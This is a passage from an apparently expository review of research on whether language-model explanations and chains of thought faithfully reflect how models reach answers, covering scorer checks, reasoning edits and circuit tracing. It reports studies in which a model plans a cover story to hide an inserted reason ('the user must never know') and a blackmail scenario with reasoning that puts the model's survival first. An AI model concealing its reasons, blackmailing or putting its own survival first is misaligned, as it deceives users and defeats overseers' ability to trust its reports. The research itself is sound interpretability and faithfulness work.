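Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect if each scorer kept its overall pass rate but made its decisions independently of the other. The search and panel passed 1,978 cases (97.2%) and Claude Sonnet 4 passed 1,097 (53.9%). The chance that both pass a case is the product of these rates, and the chance that both fail it is the product of the remainders:

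p_e = 0.972 × 0.539 + 0.028 × 0.461 ≈ 0.537

κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, but the 0.06 here understates how much the two scorers had in common. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly applied a stricter standard to the same evidence. It passed 55% of the cases that the search and panel passed, and only 2 of the 56 that they failed. With pass rates as far apart as 97.2% for the search and panel and 53.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, kappa could not have exceeded 0.064 even if Claude Sonnet 4 had passed none of those 56.

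For the grading-key hint, the two scorers' pass rates differ by only 2.9 points, but the scorers disagreed on 543 of 2,829 cases. Only the search and panel passed the explanation in 313 of these, and only Claude Sonnet 4 did in the other 230, so the disagreements largely cancelled out in the totals. Two scorers can therefore have similar pass rates without passing the same explanations. Readers can see how often the scorers disagreed, and in which direction, if a report publishes all four counts (passed by both, only the first, only the second, or neither).

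Kappa is also weak evidence of reliable scoring when nearly every explanation passes. *The Self-Report Inversion* (2026), a self-published study of two Claude models, gives a kappa of 1.0 for two rounds of scoring on 36 reports. But almost all the reports in that experiment named the cue, so the two rounds had hardly any chance to differ. The paper calls the figure a ceiling artefact.

### Checking the scorer by hand

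Two scorers can agree and both be wrong, and Young had no human verdicts to compare them with. A more careful procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the criterion before scoring anything, including what to do when an explanation mentions the cue and then dismisses it.
2. Read a random sample of the explanations that the scorer passed and another of those it failed.
3. Look for explanations that stop before they reach the reason.
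4. Score everything again with a second scorer, and report both rates.
5. Score explanations from runs where the cue was absent or had no effect.

The samples in step 2 give a corrected rate:

corrected rate = (share passed × share of passes that are right) + (share failed × share of failures that are wrong)

Suppose a keyword search marks 300 of 1,000 explanations as naming the cause. The tester reads 100 of those 300 and finds that 85 do name it, then reads 100 of the other 700 and finds that 10 do. The corrected rate of explanations that name the cause is 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 32.5%. A tester who read only explanations the search had marked would have estimated 25.5%.

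In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) checked a phrase search for errors in both directions. Four small models explained their answers to questions that came with an expert's opinion, and the search used five phrase patterns to find explanations that mentioned the expert. For one model, it flagged 41 explanations, of which 35 did mention the expert. The other six came from a group of questions that were themselves about a specialist.

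To find missed mentions, Eftekharizadeh ran three much broader searches over the explanations without a match, read every candidate, and found only eight more mentions among all 8,464 explanations. In seven of them, the 48-token limit had cut the text off just before the word for the expert. After these corrections, three models still named the cue in under 2% of explanations and the fourth in 6.4%, so missed mentions don't explain the low rates. But the 48-token limit also excludes any mention of the expert that would have come later. Zaman and Srivastava found that larger inference-time budgets greatly increased how often models mentioned hints.

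A second scorer is cheap. Young paid $48.99 for Claude Sonnet 4 to score all 10,276 cases. Its rate and the rate from the search and panel give a range of 69.7% to 82.6%, which is more informative than either rate alone.

### Mentions of a cue that had no effect

An explanation can also name a cue that had no effect. Eftekharizadeh found that Qwen3-8B named the expert in 3.12% of cases where it followed the expert and 16.70% of cases where it resisted, and reads the mentions in the resisted cases as open disagreement. Roughly 86 of the model's 136 mentions came from those cases, so a mention meant the cue had probably not worked. The other two models in the comparison named the expert slightly more often when they followed the cue.

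A scorer can find mentions of a cue even when the question contains none. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, told 11 models to check each question for hints and state any they found. The scorer counted every response to a hinted question as acknowledging the hint. It also counted 68.2% of responses as doing so when Mehta gave some of the models the same instruction with questions that contained no hint.

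Mehta concludes that the instruction makes models report hints that aren't there. The scoring doesn't establish this, because it counted any response containing a word such as "hint", "metadata" or "notice" as a report. A model that obeyed the instruction and wrote "I notice no hints" would be counted as reporting one. Mehta acknowledges that nobody checked the scorer by hand. Until someone reads the 150 flagged responses to see how many were denials, neither the 68.2% nor the 100% is reliable.

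### How the question's wording changes the report

Without the instruction to look for hints, Mehta's scorer found an acknowledgment in 20.7% of responses. This rate counts every hinted question, including those where the model ignored the hint, so it isn't comparable with Young's rates. The rate was almost the same, 21.8%, when the models were told that researchers were monitoring their reasoning.

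The instruction to look for hints also seemed to change the answers. In a separate comparison, models chose the hinted option 53.2% of the time with the instruction and 29.5% without it, and their accuracy was 27.7% with it and 43.6% without it. Mehta did not match the questions across conditions, so some of the difference may be due to question difficulty. A tester can keep the instruction from affecting the answer by asking about hints after the model has answered.

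A follow-up question can still suggest its own answer. Mehta later asked the models whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced them. In 99.4% of replies in the default condition, the models said they had noticed. Mehta takes this as evidence that the models had deliberately left the hints out of their explanations. But the hints were still in the conversation, so a model could have found one only after the question mentioned hints. A model can also notice a hint without being influenced by it.

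Small changes in the prompt's wording can matter as much as the choice of scorer. *The Self-Report Inversion* asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 30 numerical estimates and planted a misleading number in each question. One question included the claim that some sources put Senegal's population at 54 million, about three times the true figure. When asked what "could bias" the estimate, the models named the planted number in nearly 100% of reports. When asked what had actually changed the estimate, they named it in 8.9% of reports written before the estimate and 5.0% of those written after.

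The first wording doesn't ask about the cause at all. A planted number could bias an estimate whether or not it did, so "yes" is always correct and tells the tester nothing. The second wording produced a more useful signal:

| Estimate | Reports | Named the planted number |
|---|---|---|
| Moved at least 15% towards the planted number | 24 | 10 (41.7%) |
| Did not | 336 | 15 (4.5%) |

Under the second wording, the estimate had moved in 10 of the 25 cases where the report named the number, compared with 24 of all 360 cases. The models still failed to name the number in 14 of the 24 cases where it seemed to matter.

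These figures rest on only 24 moved estimates, and the scoring rule changed along with the question. For the second wording, a report counted only if it claimed that the number had influenced the estimate. When 60 of these reports were rescored under the earlier, looser rule, between 42% and 79% counted, depending on the group, and reports were no longer more likely to count where the number had shifted the model's typical answer. The scoring rule therefore has to match what the question asks for.

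When Javadov and colleagues gave a model both a text and an image, their prompt distinguished describing an input from saying that it had influence. They also told the model that finding an input irrelevant was a normal outcome, which gave it an acceptable way to say that an input didn't matter.

### Changing only the framing

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested models' reports about their own state during a task, such as how much strain they were under. A report passes if it stays the same when the framing changes but the functional state does not.

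Szeider had Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 submit data to a validator that rejected every attempt with a new requirement. With every action, the models rated their state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). In one version, they also had a tool described as clearing "accumulated state" and returning the system to a neutral baseline. The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. In the control version, the extra tool only reported that the system was running normally.

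No model completed the task in any of the 200 runs, including the follow-up experiments. Yet ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after a model used the reset tool. The fall ranged from 0.38 for GPT-5.1 to 1.52 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0 to 0.57 after the neutral tool. For GPT-5.1, the difference between the two tools could be due to chance.

Further runs separated the effect of the tool's description from that of its reply. The reassuring description lowered ratings by 1.29 points even when the reply was plain. Szeider also told the models to ignore such language and rate only their progress. Ratings still fell for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

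Szeider points out two possible interpretations of the result. The models may have written ratings that suited the description, without any change in their internal state. Or the description may have changed that state, much as a placebo can reduce a patient's pain, and the models may have reported the change accurately. The ratings were a poor guide to progress on the task in either case, but they were unfaithful only under the first interpretation.

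A tester can remove this ambiguity for explanations of reasoning by changing the framing after the model has answered, when new text can no longer affect how it reached the answer. The tester could save a conversation in which a hint changed the answer, then continue one copy with a plain request for reasons and another with a message that a tool has cleared all outside influences, followed by the same request. If the model names the hint less often after the message, the framing has changed the explanation, because the cause of the answer is the same in both copies.

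Szeider's results are a reason to run that test but only weak evidence about its outcome. A rating of strain has no obvious correct value, so a model may rely heavily on whatever the context suggests. A hint also remains in the prompt, where the model can point to it.

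## Editing the written reasoning

To find out whether a chain of thought helped to produce the answer, researchers mostly use four kinds of edit:

| Edit | Procedure | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cut the reasoning off partway and ask for the answer | Whether the rest of the reasoning made a difference |
| Inserted error | Replace one step with a wrong version and let the model continue | Whether later steps and the answer follow the written step |
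| Inserted thought | Add a reason that the model did not write | Whether the model acts on the reason, and whether it reports it when asked |
| Attention suppression | Leave the text in place but stop later positions from reading one passage | Which later steps draw on that passage |

### Cutting the reasoning short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced truncation and inserted errors as tests of whether a model has settled on its answer before writing out its reasoning. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions from eight sets, cut each chain of thought after every sentence, and asked for the answer each time. Their score is the average rate at which the cut chains led to a different answer from the complete chain. It was 0.44 for algebra word problems and 0.02 for easy school science, where the reasoning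 changed the answer in under 10% of cases.

A model's answers can depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning barely improves its accuracy. On a set of logic questions, the score for this dependence was 0.26, the second highest, although writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

The average curve can also misrepresent individual chains. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), the average probability of an answer rose steadily as more of the reasoning became available, but in individual chains it mostly jumped at one point.

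A more serious problem appears in Dalton (2026), *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*. Dalton tested Olmo 3 7B Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on 100 addition problems. Two versions of the model from different stages of training got 98% and 99% right with no chain of thought. They got 17% to 22% right with two-thirds of a chain of thought, and 89% to 96% with the complete chain.

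The model could do these sums without writing anything, but a tester who looked only at the cut at two-thirds would conclude that it needed the last third of its reasoning. Dalton suggests that a half-finished calculation may draw the model towards the partial results in the text. A changed answer after truncation can therefore mean that the remaining text interfered, so the tester should always separately report the answer the model gives with no written reasoning.

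### Inserting an error

In one of Lanham and colleagues' problems, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four. The model correctly reasoned that 24% of 30% is 7.2%. The experimenters changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20% and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. The answer depended on the written step, since the question still said 24%.

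Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran this kind of test on a much larger scale. They took questions that Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, had answered correctly in several steps. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. A language model then sorted 21,238 continuations by whether Gemma had ignored the error, corrected it openly, or followed it to a wrong answer:

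| Questions | Accuracy without edits | Ignored | Corrected | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The edits changed numbers or operations in the mathematics problems but introduced false statements in the other sets, so Jia and Mu also changed numbers in a harder set of multi-step arithmetic problems. Gemma followed 64.5% of those errors. Adding one to a number had about the same effect as more than doubling it.

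The split between "ignored" and "corrected" is unreliable. Among continuations that had not followed the error, the share classed as "ignored" ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% when Jia and Mu reworded the scoring instructions. The rate of followed errors is more stable, but human annotators put it at 24% in a random sample from the hard reasoning tasks, compared with 44% from the automatic label. The annotators still found fewer followed errors on the exam questions (15%) and none on school mathematics.

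Factors other than difficulty also affect how often a model follows errors inserted into its reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 got only 20.2% of the hard reasoning questions right without edits, yet it followed just 16.8% of the errors. Jia and Mu attribute the low rate to the model learning to check its work during reasoning training.

Many testers count only whether the final answer changes, which loses the difference between a model that ignores an error and one that notices it. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, inserted errors while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was adding two three-digit numbers, and read 60 of its continuations:

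| What the model did next | Share | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% | right |
| Carried the error through | 3.3% | wrong |
| Added a step that cancelled the error | 10.0% | right |
| Finished the wrong sum, then gave the right answer anyway | 13.3% | right |

In an example of cancelling, the experimenters changed 100 to 500 while the model was breaking 252 + 175 into parts. The model then wrote "252 + 500 − 325" and got 427, the correct total. Nobody would add these numbers that way, so it had presumably already worked out the total and chosen the subtraction to reach it. In an example of the last kind, the written steps came to 601, but the model gave the correct sum, 901.

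The result is harder to interpret when the model openly corrects the edited step. The model may have rechecked the step, which would mean it used the reasoning, or it may have corrected the step because it no longer led to an answer the model already had. A tester who looks only at final answers will count both kinds of correction as evidence that the model didn't use its reasoning.

### Inserting a reason and asking about it

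In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 requests for lists of five, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models nearly always included. The researchers inserted a first-person instruction to avoid that item into the model's chain of thought, along with a reason. Some reasons were extreme ("HE IS A HUMAN. I HATE HUMAN"), and others were plausible, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name.

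Three models answered each request 100 times without a passage, 100 times with the extreme one and 100 times with the plausible one, for a total of 45,000 samples. Without a passage, the expected item appeared in over 99% of lists. With one, it appeared in between 7% and 44%. The experimenters then asked why the model hadn't mentioned the item. They counted a reply as disclosure only if it restated the inserted reason and presented it as part of the model's own decision:

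| Model | Inserted reason | Item still listed | Replies that disclose the reason | Highest possible rate when the item was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | extreme | 26.4% | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | extreme | 8.1% | 17.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | extreme | 7.8% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | plausible | 43.6% | 35.3% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | plausible | 7.1% | 70.9% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | plausible | 13.9% | 14.2% | 16.5% |

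The experimenters asked the question in all 30,000 samples with an inserted passage, including those where the item was still on the list and there was nothing to disclose. The last column corrects for this by dividing the disclosure rate by the share of lists without the item, assuming that every disclosure came from such a list. The correction barely changes the rate for the extreme reasons, but after it, DeepSeek-R1 may have disclosed the plausible ones more than half the time.

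### Whether the models concealed the reason

Hao and colleagues conclude that models "conceal" the influence of the inserted text. A model conceals this influence only if it still had access to the reason when it answered the follow-up question and withheld it.

Chat software for reasoning models often deletes earlier reasoning before the next turn. If that happened here, the model could only guess why it had left Einstein out. The paper doesn't state whether the reasoning stayed in the conversation for all 30,000 questions. Its appendices contain two full conversations with DeepSeek-R1. In one, after the follow-up question, the model writes in its reasoning that it excluded Einstein out of "personal resentment toward humanity", plans a cover story, and adds that "the user must never know". In that case the model had access to the reason and withheld it. In the other, the model describes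 its list as "intentionally provocative" but never mentions hatred of humans. It could have written that description from the visible list alone, which had already named Einstein as a notable omission.

Qwen3-235B provides better evidence of access to earlier reasoning, since it disclosed plausible reasons in 70.9% of replies. A model might guess that it had left out Coca-Cola because of sugar, but it would be unlikely to guess the claim about Einstein and pseudo-scientific groups. Qwen3-235B probably had access to most of the plausible reasons, and nothing obvious would have made the extreme ones less accessible. It disclosed the extreme reasons much less often, which suggests that it reported reasons selectively. Qwen3-8B's low rates for both kinds don't support the same inference, because they could also mean that it couldn't access its earlier reasoning or didn't use it.

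The prompt may have encouraged the secrecy. In the appendix conversations, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) states that the model's reasoning is private and that users can't see it without permission, so a model that withholds the reason is arguably following instructions. The experimenters also wrote the hateful passage in the model's voice, so the model may be continuing a character they created when it talks of resentment. These conversations show that a model can plan to hide a reason in this setting, but not that it would hide reasons it wrote itself.

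A model might also disown the passage because the model didn't write it. It might reply, "That sentence appeared in my reasoning, but it isn't a view I hold." This would be fairly accurate, but it might not count as disclosure, which requires the model to present the reason as its own.

In a case study of DeepSeek-R1, Hao and colleagues examined whether the model would treat an omission as its own decision. They inserted a passage with an instruction to leave Abraham Lincoln off a list of presidents. When the passage was in the user's message, the model attributed the omission to the user. When it was in the system prompt, the model referred to "the assistant's think section". The model called the omission "my own decision" only when the passage was in its chain of thought. The passage contained those exact words, so the model may have repeated them. A fairer test would use reasons the model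 wrote itself, on lists where it sometimes leaves the item out unprompted. It would also compare the model's answers to follow-up questions with and without the earlier reasoning in view.

The paper's evidence from the model's activations is inconclusive. For Qwen3-8B, the experimenters compared activations during the replies with directions in activation space that represent traits. The strongest correlations were 0.56 for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), 0.44 for "evil" and 0.41 for dishonesty. These are the highest values across the listed items, not averages, and they were almost the same when the reasons were plausible. The experimenters didn't compare these replies with ones that disclosed the reason, or with ordinary replies to a user who points out an omission. A polite reply that begins by praising the user's question may well score high on sycophancy whether or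 not it hides anything.

The replies that gave some other reason for the omission were still unfaithful, because they left out the effect of the inserted passage, which had removed the item from most lists.

### Blocking the model's attention to a passage

Dalton used an edit that leaves every word in place. Attention suppression blocks later positions from drawing on a chosen passage, in every layer, while the rest of the text stays readable. The tester then measures how far the model's probabilities for the next tokens move, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

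D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

P is the set of probabilities without the block, and Q is the set with it. The result is 0 if the block doesn't change the probabilities. Dalton scored each passage by its largest average effect on any single later passage or on the final answer.

Addition suits this test because the intermediate results are known. In each column, the model has to add two digits and any carry from the column to the right. Dalton compared three versions of Olmo 3: one after training on example answers, one after further training on preferred answers, and the final one after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In the two later versions, blocking a statement that used a carry, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6", changed the text that followed more than it did in the earliest version. Blocking a restatement of the problem had little effect in any version.

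Part of that increase isn't specific to carries, since the average effect that blocking any passage had on the next one rose from 0.75 to 1.42 between the earliest and the final version. Greater dependence didn't guarantee better answers. The middle version depended heavily on carry statements but gained no accuracy from writing out its reasoning.

Dalton then let the models write new continuations with the block in place. Blocking only the statement that used the carry did little more damage than blocking a random passage. The preceding statement often gave the carry too ("write 2, carry 1"), so the model could still find it there. With both statements blocked, accuracy fell much further:

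| Version | No block | Both carry statements blocked | Random pair blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 92.9% | 57.1% | 89.3% |
| After preference training | 78.6% | 60.7% | 71.4% |
| Final | 92.9% | 53.6% | 78.6% |

A tester who blocked one statement at a time would have missed this, just as a tester who makes single edits to a prompt misses a cause when another cause is sufficient by itself. The sample is small. Dalton reports 51 problems, but all of these percentages are multiples of 1/28, so they probably come from 28. The percentages don't show that the final version depends on carry statements more than the earliest does, so the evidence for a change with training comes from the tests on fixed text. Blocking both statements also changed digits in other columns and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the loss of the carry may not explain the whole fall.

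### Reading a carry and changing it

Dalton also looked for the carry in the activations using probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to read a piece of information from activations. At the end of the prompt, probes identified whether a column would receive a carry with 71% accuracy in the earliest version and 74% in the final one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common case. Two-thirds of the way through the written reasoning, their accuracy was 57% and 61%, close to guessing.

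A probe can succeed by detecting something that only correlates with a carry, such as large digits in the column to the right. To find out whether the model uses the carry information, the tester has to change it and check whether the answer changes as expected. For example, 47 + 25 = 72 and 41 + 21 = 62 have the same tens digits in the numbers being added and the same units digit in the total, but only the first sum carries a 1 into the tens. If the tester replaces the model's carry information in the first sum with that from the second, the answer should change from 72 to 62 and nothing else should change.

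Dalton built four-digit pairs on this principle and tried three interventions:

- Pushing activations along the direction that the probe had found had no more effect than pushing them along unrelated directions.
- A second method learned which part of the activations to swap between the two problems. In 64 new pairs, it produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for the earliest version and 12.5% for the final one.
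- Patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another, never produced the complete predicted answer in 64 pairs when Dalton replaced the activations at the eight tokens before the calculation.

Despite these failures, the model may use an internal carry that is spread over more layers and positions than Dalton changed, or represented in a form that these methods can't isolate. But detecting a carry with probes doesn't by itself establish that the model computes with it.

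### Text that is used, complete or true

Editing tests most directly show that a model uses its written reasoning. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) calls a step "true-thinking" if the model follows it in producing the answer and "decorative" if it has minimal effect. "True" here means that the model used the step, so a step can be true-thinking even if the reasoning omits something that mattered or misdescribes how the model got from one step to the next.

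A model's written reasoning can affect its answer while leaving out something that influenced the reasoning. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, gave a version of DeepSeek-R1 exam questions with a professor's hint that pointed to a wrong answer. For 40 questions on which the hint worked, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They then copied the beginning of that chain into a prompt with no hint and had the model finish it 100 times for each length copied. The model chose the hinted answer more often as they copied more of the chain, usually with a gradual rise, so the copied text carried the hint's influence without mentioning it.

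This also limits what the test Zaman and Srivastava used can establish. They took chains of thought that left out a hint and replaced each one entirely with three dots. If the answer changed, they counted the original chain as faithful. A change indicates that the answer depended on the chain, but the chain still leaves out the hint.

Reasoning can be wrong about the problem and still accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Dalton found ten addition problems that both the earliest and final versions of Olmo 3 answered correctly without written reasoning, but for which the earliest version had written faulty reasoning. When given that reasoning up to its final answer, the earliest version repeated the wrong answer in all ten cases and the final version did so in seven. The models used the text despite its mistakes, and if they followed each mistaken step as written, the text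 also accurately described how they reached the wrong answer.

Conversely, a chain of thought can be correct but misdescribe how the model reached its answer. In one of Kang and colleagues' problems, 111 + 435, the chain of thought includes "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". If the model gets 541 by adding 30 to the second 511, changing that 511 to 611 should make it write 641. Across 256 problems, this kind of change had the predicted effect in only 21.1% of cases, but changing both copies of the number had the predicted effect in every case. When the copies differed, the model apparently relied on something earlier in the text, probably the two numbers in the question. If so, "511 + 30 = 541" describes only one of the ways the model could reach 541.

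### When the edit changes the mechanism

Those two copies disagree only because the experimenters changed one of them. The model may normally take 541 from the preceding line and use another source only when there is an inconsistency. If so, the test would understate how important the written step usually is.

Kang and colleagues tested this by recording attention patterns from 20 other, unedited addition problems and imposing them on the edited problems. This raised the share of cases in which the model followed the changed number from 21.1% to 73.3%. Imposing attention patterns from edited runs gave 14.7%, so interfering with attention alone didn't cause the increase. Changing the number's activations in the middle layers also had more effect than changing the text, which suggests that earlier layers detect the mismatch and later ones adapt to it.

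This is good evidence for that step in that model. The effect was weaker for most other steps, and imposed attention lowered the rate for the step that copies the final sum. The experimenters also generated all 256 chains from one template based on the model's usual style, so even the unedited text was not entirely the model's own.

Macar and colleagues call an edit off-policy if the model would not plausibly have written it at that point, and on-policy if it might have. They compared the two in a scenario where a model can blackmail a man by threatening to reveal his affair. To discourage blackmail, they inserted sentences into the model's reasoning that expressed, for example, doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences that they wrote by hand, or took from another model or another chain of thought, changed the rate of blackmail very little on average. For the on-policy edits, they had the model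 write many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

Some of that difference may come from the content of the sentences. The experimenters matched the sentences by general meaning, and a sentence of doubt that the model writes in context may also include a specific objection to the plan. Even so, a handwritten sentence that has no effect is weak evidence that the model ignores its reasoning.

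Resampling can also test a reason that the model gave. Some chains of thought in the blackmail scenario contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". To test whether such a statement mattered, Macar and colleagues deleted it and let the model continue from that point 100 times. Models often return to an idea after losing the sentence that expressed it, so the experimenters kept only continuations in which it never reappeared. They then calculated

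importance = D(outcomes without the idea ‖ outcomes with the original sentence)

with the same divergence as before. For statements about survival, the result was only about 0.001 to 0.003, so the stated motive seems to have had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences that planned the blackmail scored higher, but that result is harder to interpret. A continuation that never returns to a plan for blackmail is likely to be one in which the model has decided against it, so the selection itself favours a different outcome.

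On-policy edits can't replace every inserted error, because resampling can't produce a mistake that the model never makes. Jia and Mu accept that their edits are unnatural, but argue that models increasingly continue from text they didn't write, such as a faulty result from a software tool or another model's reasoning. An inserted error is a realistic test of whether wrong text changes the answer in those situations, but a less reliable test of how much a model depends on reasoning it wrote itself.

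## Tracing how a model adds 36 and 59

When a model does a sum without writing any steps, there are no steps to edit, so the tester has to find out how the model did the sum internally and compare that with its explanation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. Asked to explain briefly how it got that, it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), "carried the 1", and then added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

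Schools teach this method, and it gives the right answer, but the researchers found a different one in the model's activations. One set of features estimated the size of the total while another computed its last digit.

### A replacement model that people can read

Besides its attention heads, each layer of a language model has a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, that processes the information at each position. An MLP is made up of simple units called neurons, which are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a way around this problem:

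1. Train a substitute for the MLPs, built from features that respond to narrower and more recognisable things than neurons do. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.
2. Run the original model on one prompt and record where the substitute's output differs from that of the real MLPs. Add these differences back as error terms, and copy the original model's attention patterns. The resulting replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.
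3. Calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and draw the result as an attribution graph.
4. Prune the graph by removing the parts that contributed little. This usually leaves about a tenth of the features and other nodes, and the smaller graph explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour.
5. Label the remaining features by hand and group those that do similar work.
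6. Suppress or replace groups of features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Training the substitute means minimising

loss = Σ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + sparsity penalty

where y_ℓ is the real output of the MLP in layer ℓ, ŷ_ℓ is the substitute's version, and the penalty grows with the number and strength of active features. Without the penalty, the substitute could use thousands of features at once, and nobody could read the graph.

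Each arrow in the graph has a strength:

contribution of s to t = a_s × w_{s→t}

Here a_s is the activation of the earlier feature s, and w_{s→t} is the weight of its connection to the later feature t. The contributions to t add up to its total input, and t becomes active if that input passes a threshold. A researcher can therefore start at the answer and work backwards, asking at each step which earlier features contributed most. The trace stops wherever it reaches an error term, because error terms have no inputs and nobody can interpret them.

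The match in step 2 guarantees that the replacement model gives the same output as the original, but the replacement could still reach 95 by a different method. The researchers test for this in the last step by making those changes in the original model.

### Two paths to 95

The researchers first traced a bare version of the problem, "calc: 36+59=". To label the features, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature, with one number on each axis. A feature for a total near 92 appears as a diagonal band, because pairs with the same total lie on a diagonal. A feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 appears as a regular grid of points.

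One path in the graph approximates the sum. Features for adding a number near 57 feed into features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which feed into features for a total near 92. The labels don't match 59 and 95 exactly because each feature responds to a range of numbers, and the researchers named it after roughly the middle of that range.

The other path deals only with last digits. Features for a number ending in 9 feed into features for adding something that ends in 9. These lead to "lookup table features", which respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promote totals ending in 5. The model has in effect memorised this entry of the addition table.

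The model needs both paths to reach the answer. Of the totals ending in 5, 95 is clearly the closest to 92. Features for a total of exactly 95 receive input from both paths and promote the answer. The full graph is more complicated than this. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision, and almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

There is a mathematical reason to expect a lookup step. The input to a feature is a sum of separate contributions, so for a feature that reads the two numbers directly it has the form g(a) + h(b). Suppose such a feature should respond to any pair that totals 5, such as 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Then

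[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

If both brackets on the left are above the threshold, at least one bracket on the right must be too. The feature would then also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step between reading the numbers and representing their total. The same argument applies to the original model's neurons, so the original model probably has a lookup step too, not just the replacement.

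The model might add differently when given the bare problem than in the conversation where it explained itself. Lindsey and colleagues therefore also traced the answer 95 in that conversation and found the same set of features, from the input features to those for the total. So the model's explanation can be compared with the method it used in the same conversation.

### Suppressing and swapping features

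To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features to the negative of their original values and observed the effect on the rest of the model. When they did this to the features for a number ending in 6, the lookup features and the features for a total ending in 5 weakened, while those for a total near 92 stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features of the two numbers weakened the estimate of the total but did not affect the last-digit path.

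The model's answers also changed. With the "ends in 6" features suppressed, it confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the remaining 9 twice. But suppressing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, whereas using the 6 twice would give 92, and the researchers warn against reading much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the lookup features for 6 and 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, as expected if it had lost the last digit but kept a fairly good estimate of the total.

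The lookup features for 6 and 9 were also active in text with no visible arithmetic. One example was a list of academic references, where they were active just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count up from 1959, the year before it was founded, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the lookup features for 6 and 9 with those for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The features for 6 and 9 were also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes.

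The swap is good evidence that the lookup features determine the last digit in the original model, but it doesn't show where the tens digit comes from. Since 9 + 9 is 18, a model that carried the 1 would also have answered 98 and changed 1995 to 1998. Swapping in digits that don't produce a carry would distinguish carrying from estimating the sum separately. If the tester replaced the lookup features for 6 and 9 with those for 1 and 2, a model that carries should lose the carry and answer 83, while a model with a separate estimate near 92 should answer 93.

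The existing evidence against carrying is that the estimate of the total persisted when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the last-digit path. Part of that result may come from the procedure itself, because they hold some activations at preset values during an intervention. They regard effects on the final output as the best validation. The spread of answers over about five numbers is such an effect, and it also suggests that the tens digit doesn't depend on the lookup.

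The explanation makes several claims, and they fare differently:

| Claim in the explanation | What the tracing found |
|---|---|
| It added 6 and 9 | Lookup features combined the endings 6 and 9, though they promoted a last digit of 5 and not a total of 15 |
| It carried the 1 | No path from the last digits to the tens |
| It added 3, 5 and 1 | An estimate based on the approximate size of both numbers |
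| The result was 95 | Correct |

So the explanation gets the last digit about right and misdescribes the rest.

### Learning to add and learning to explain

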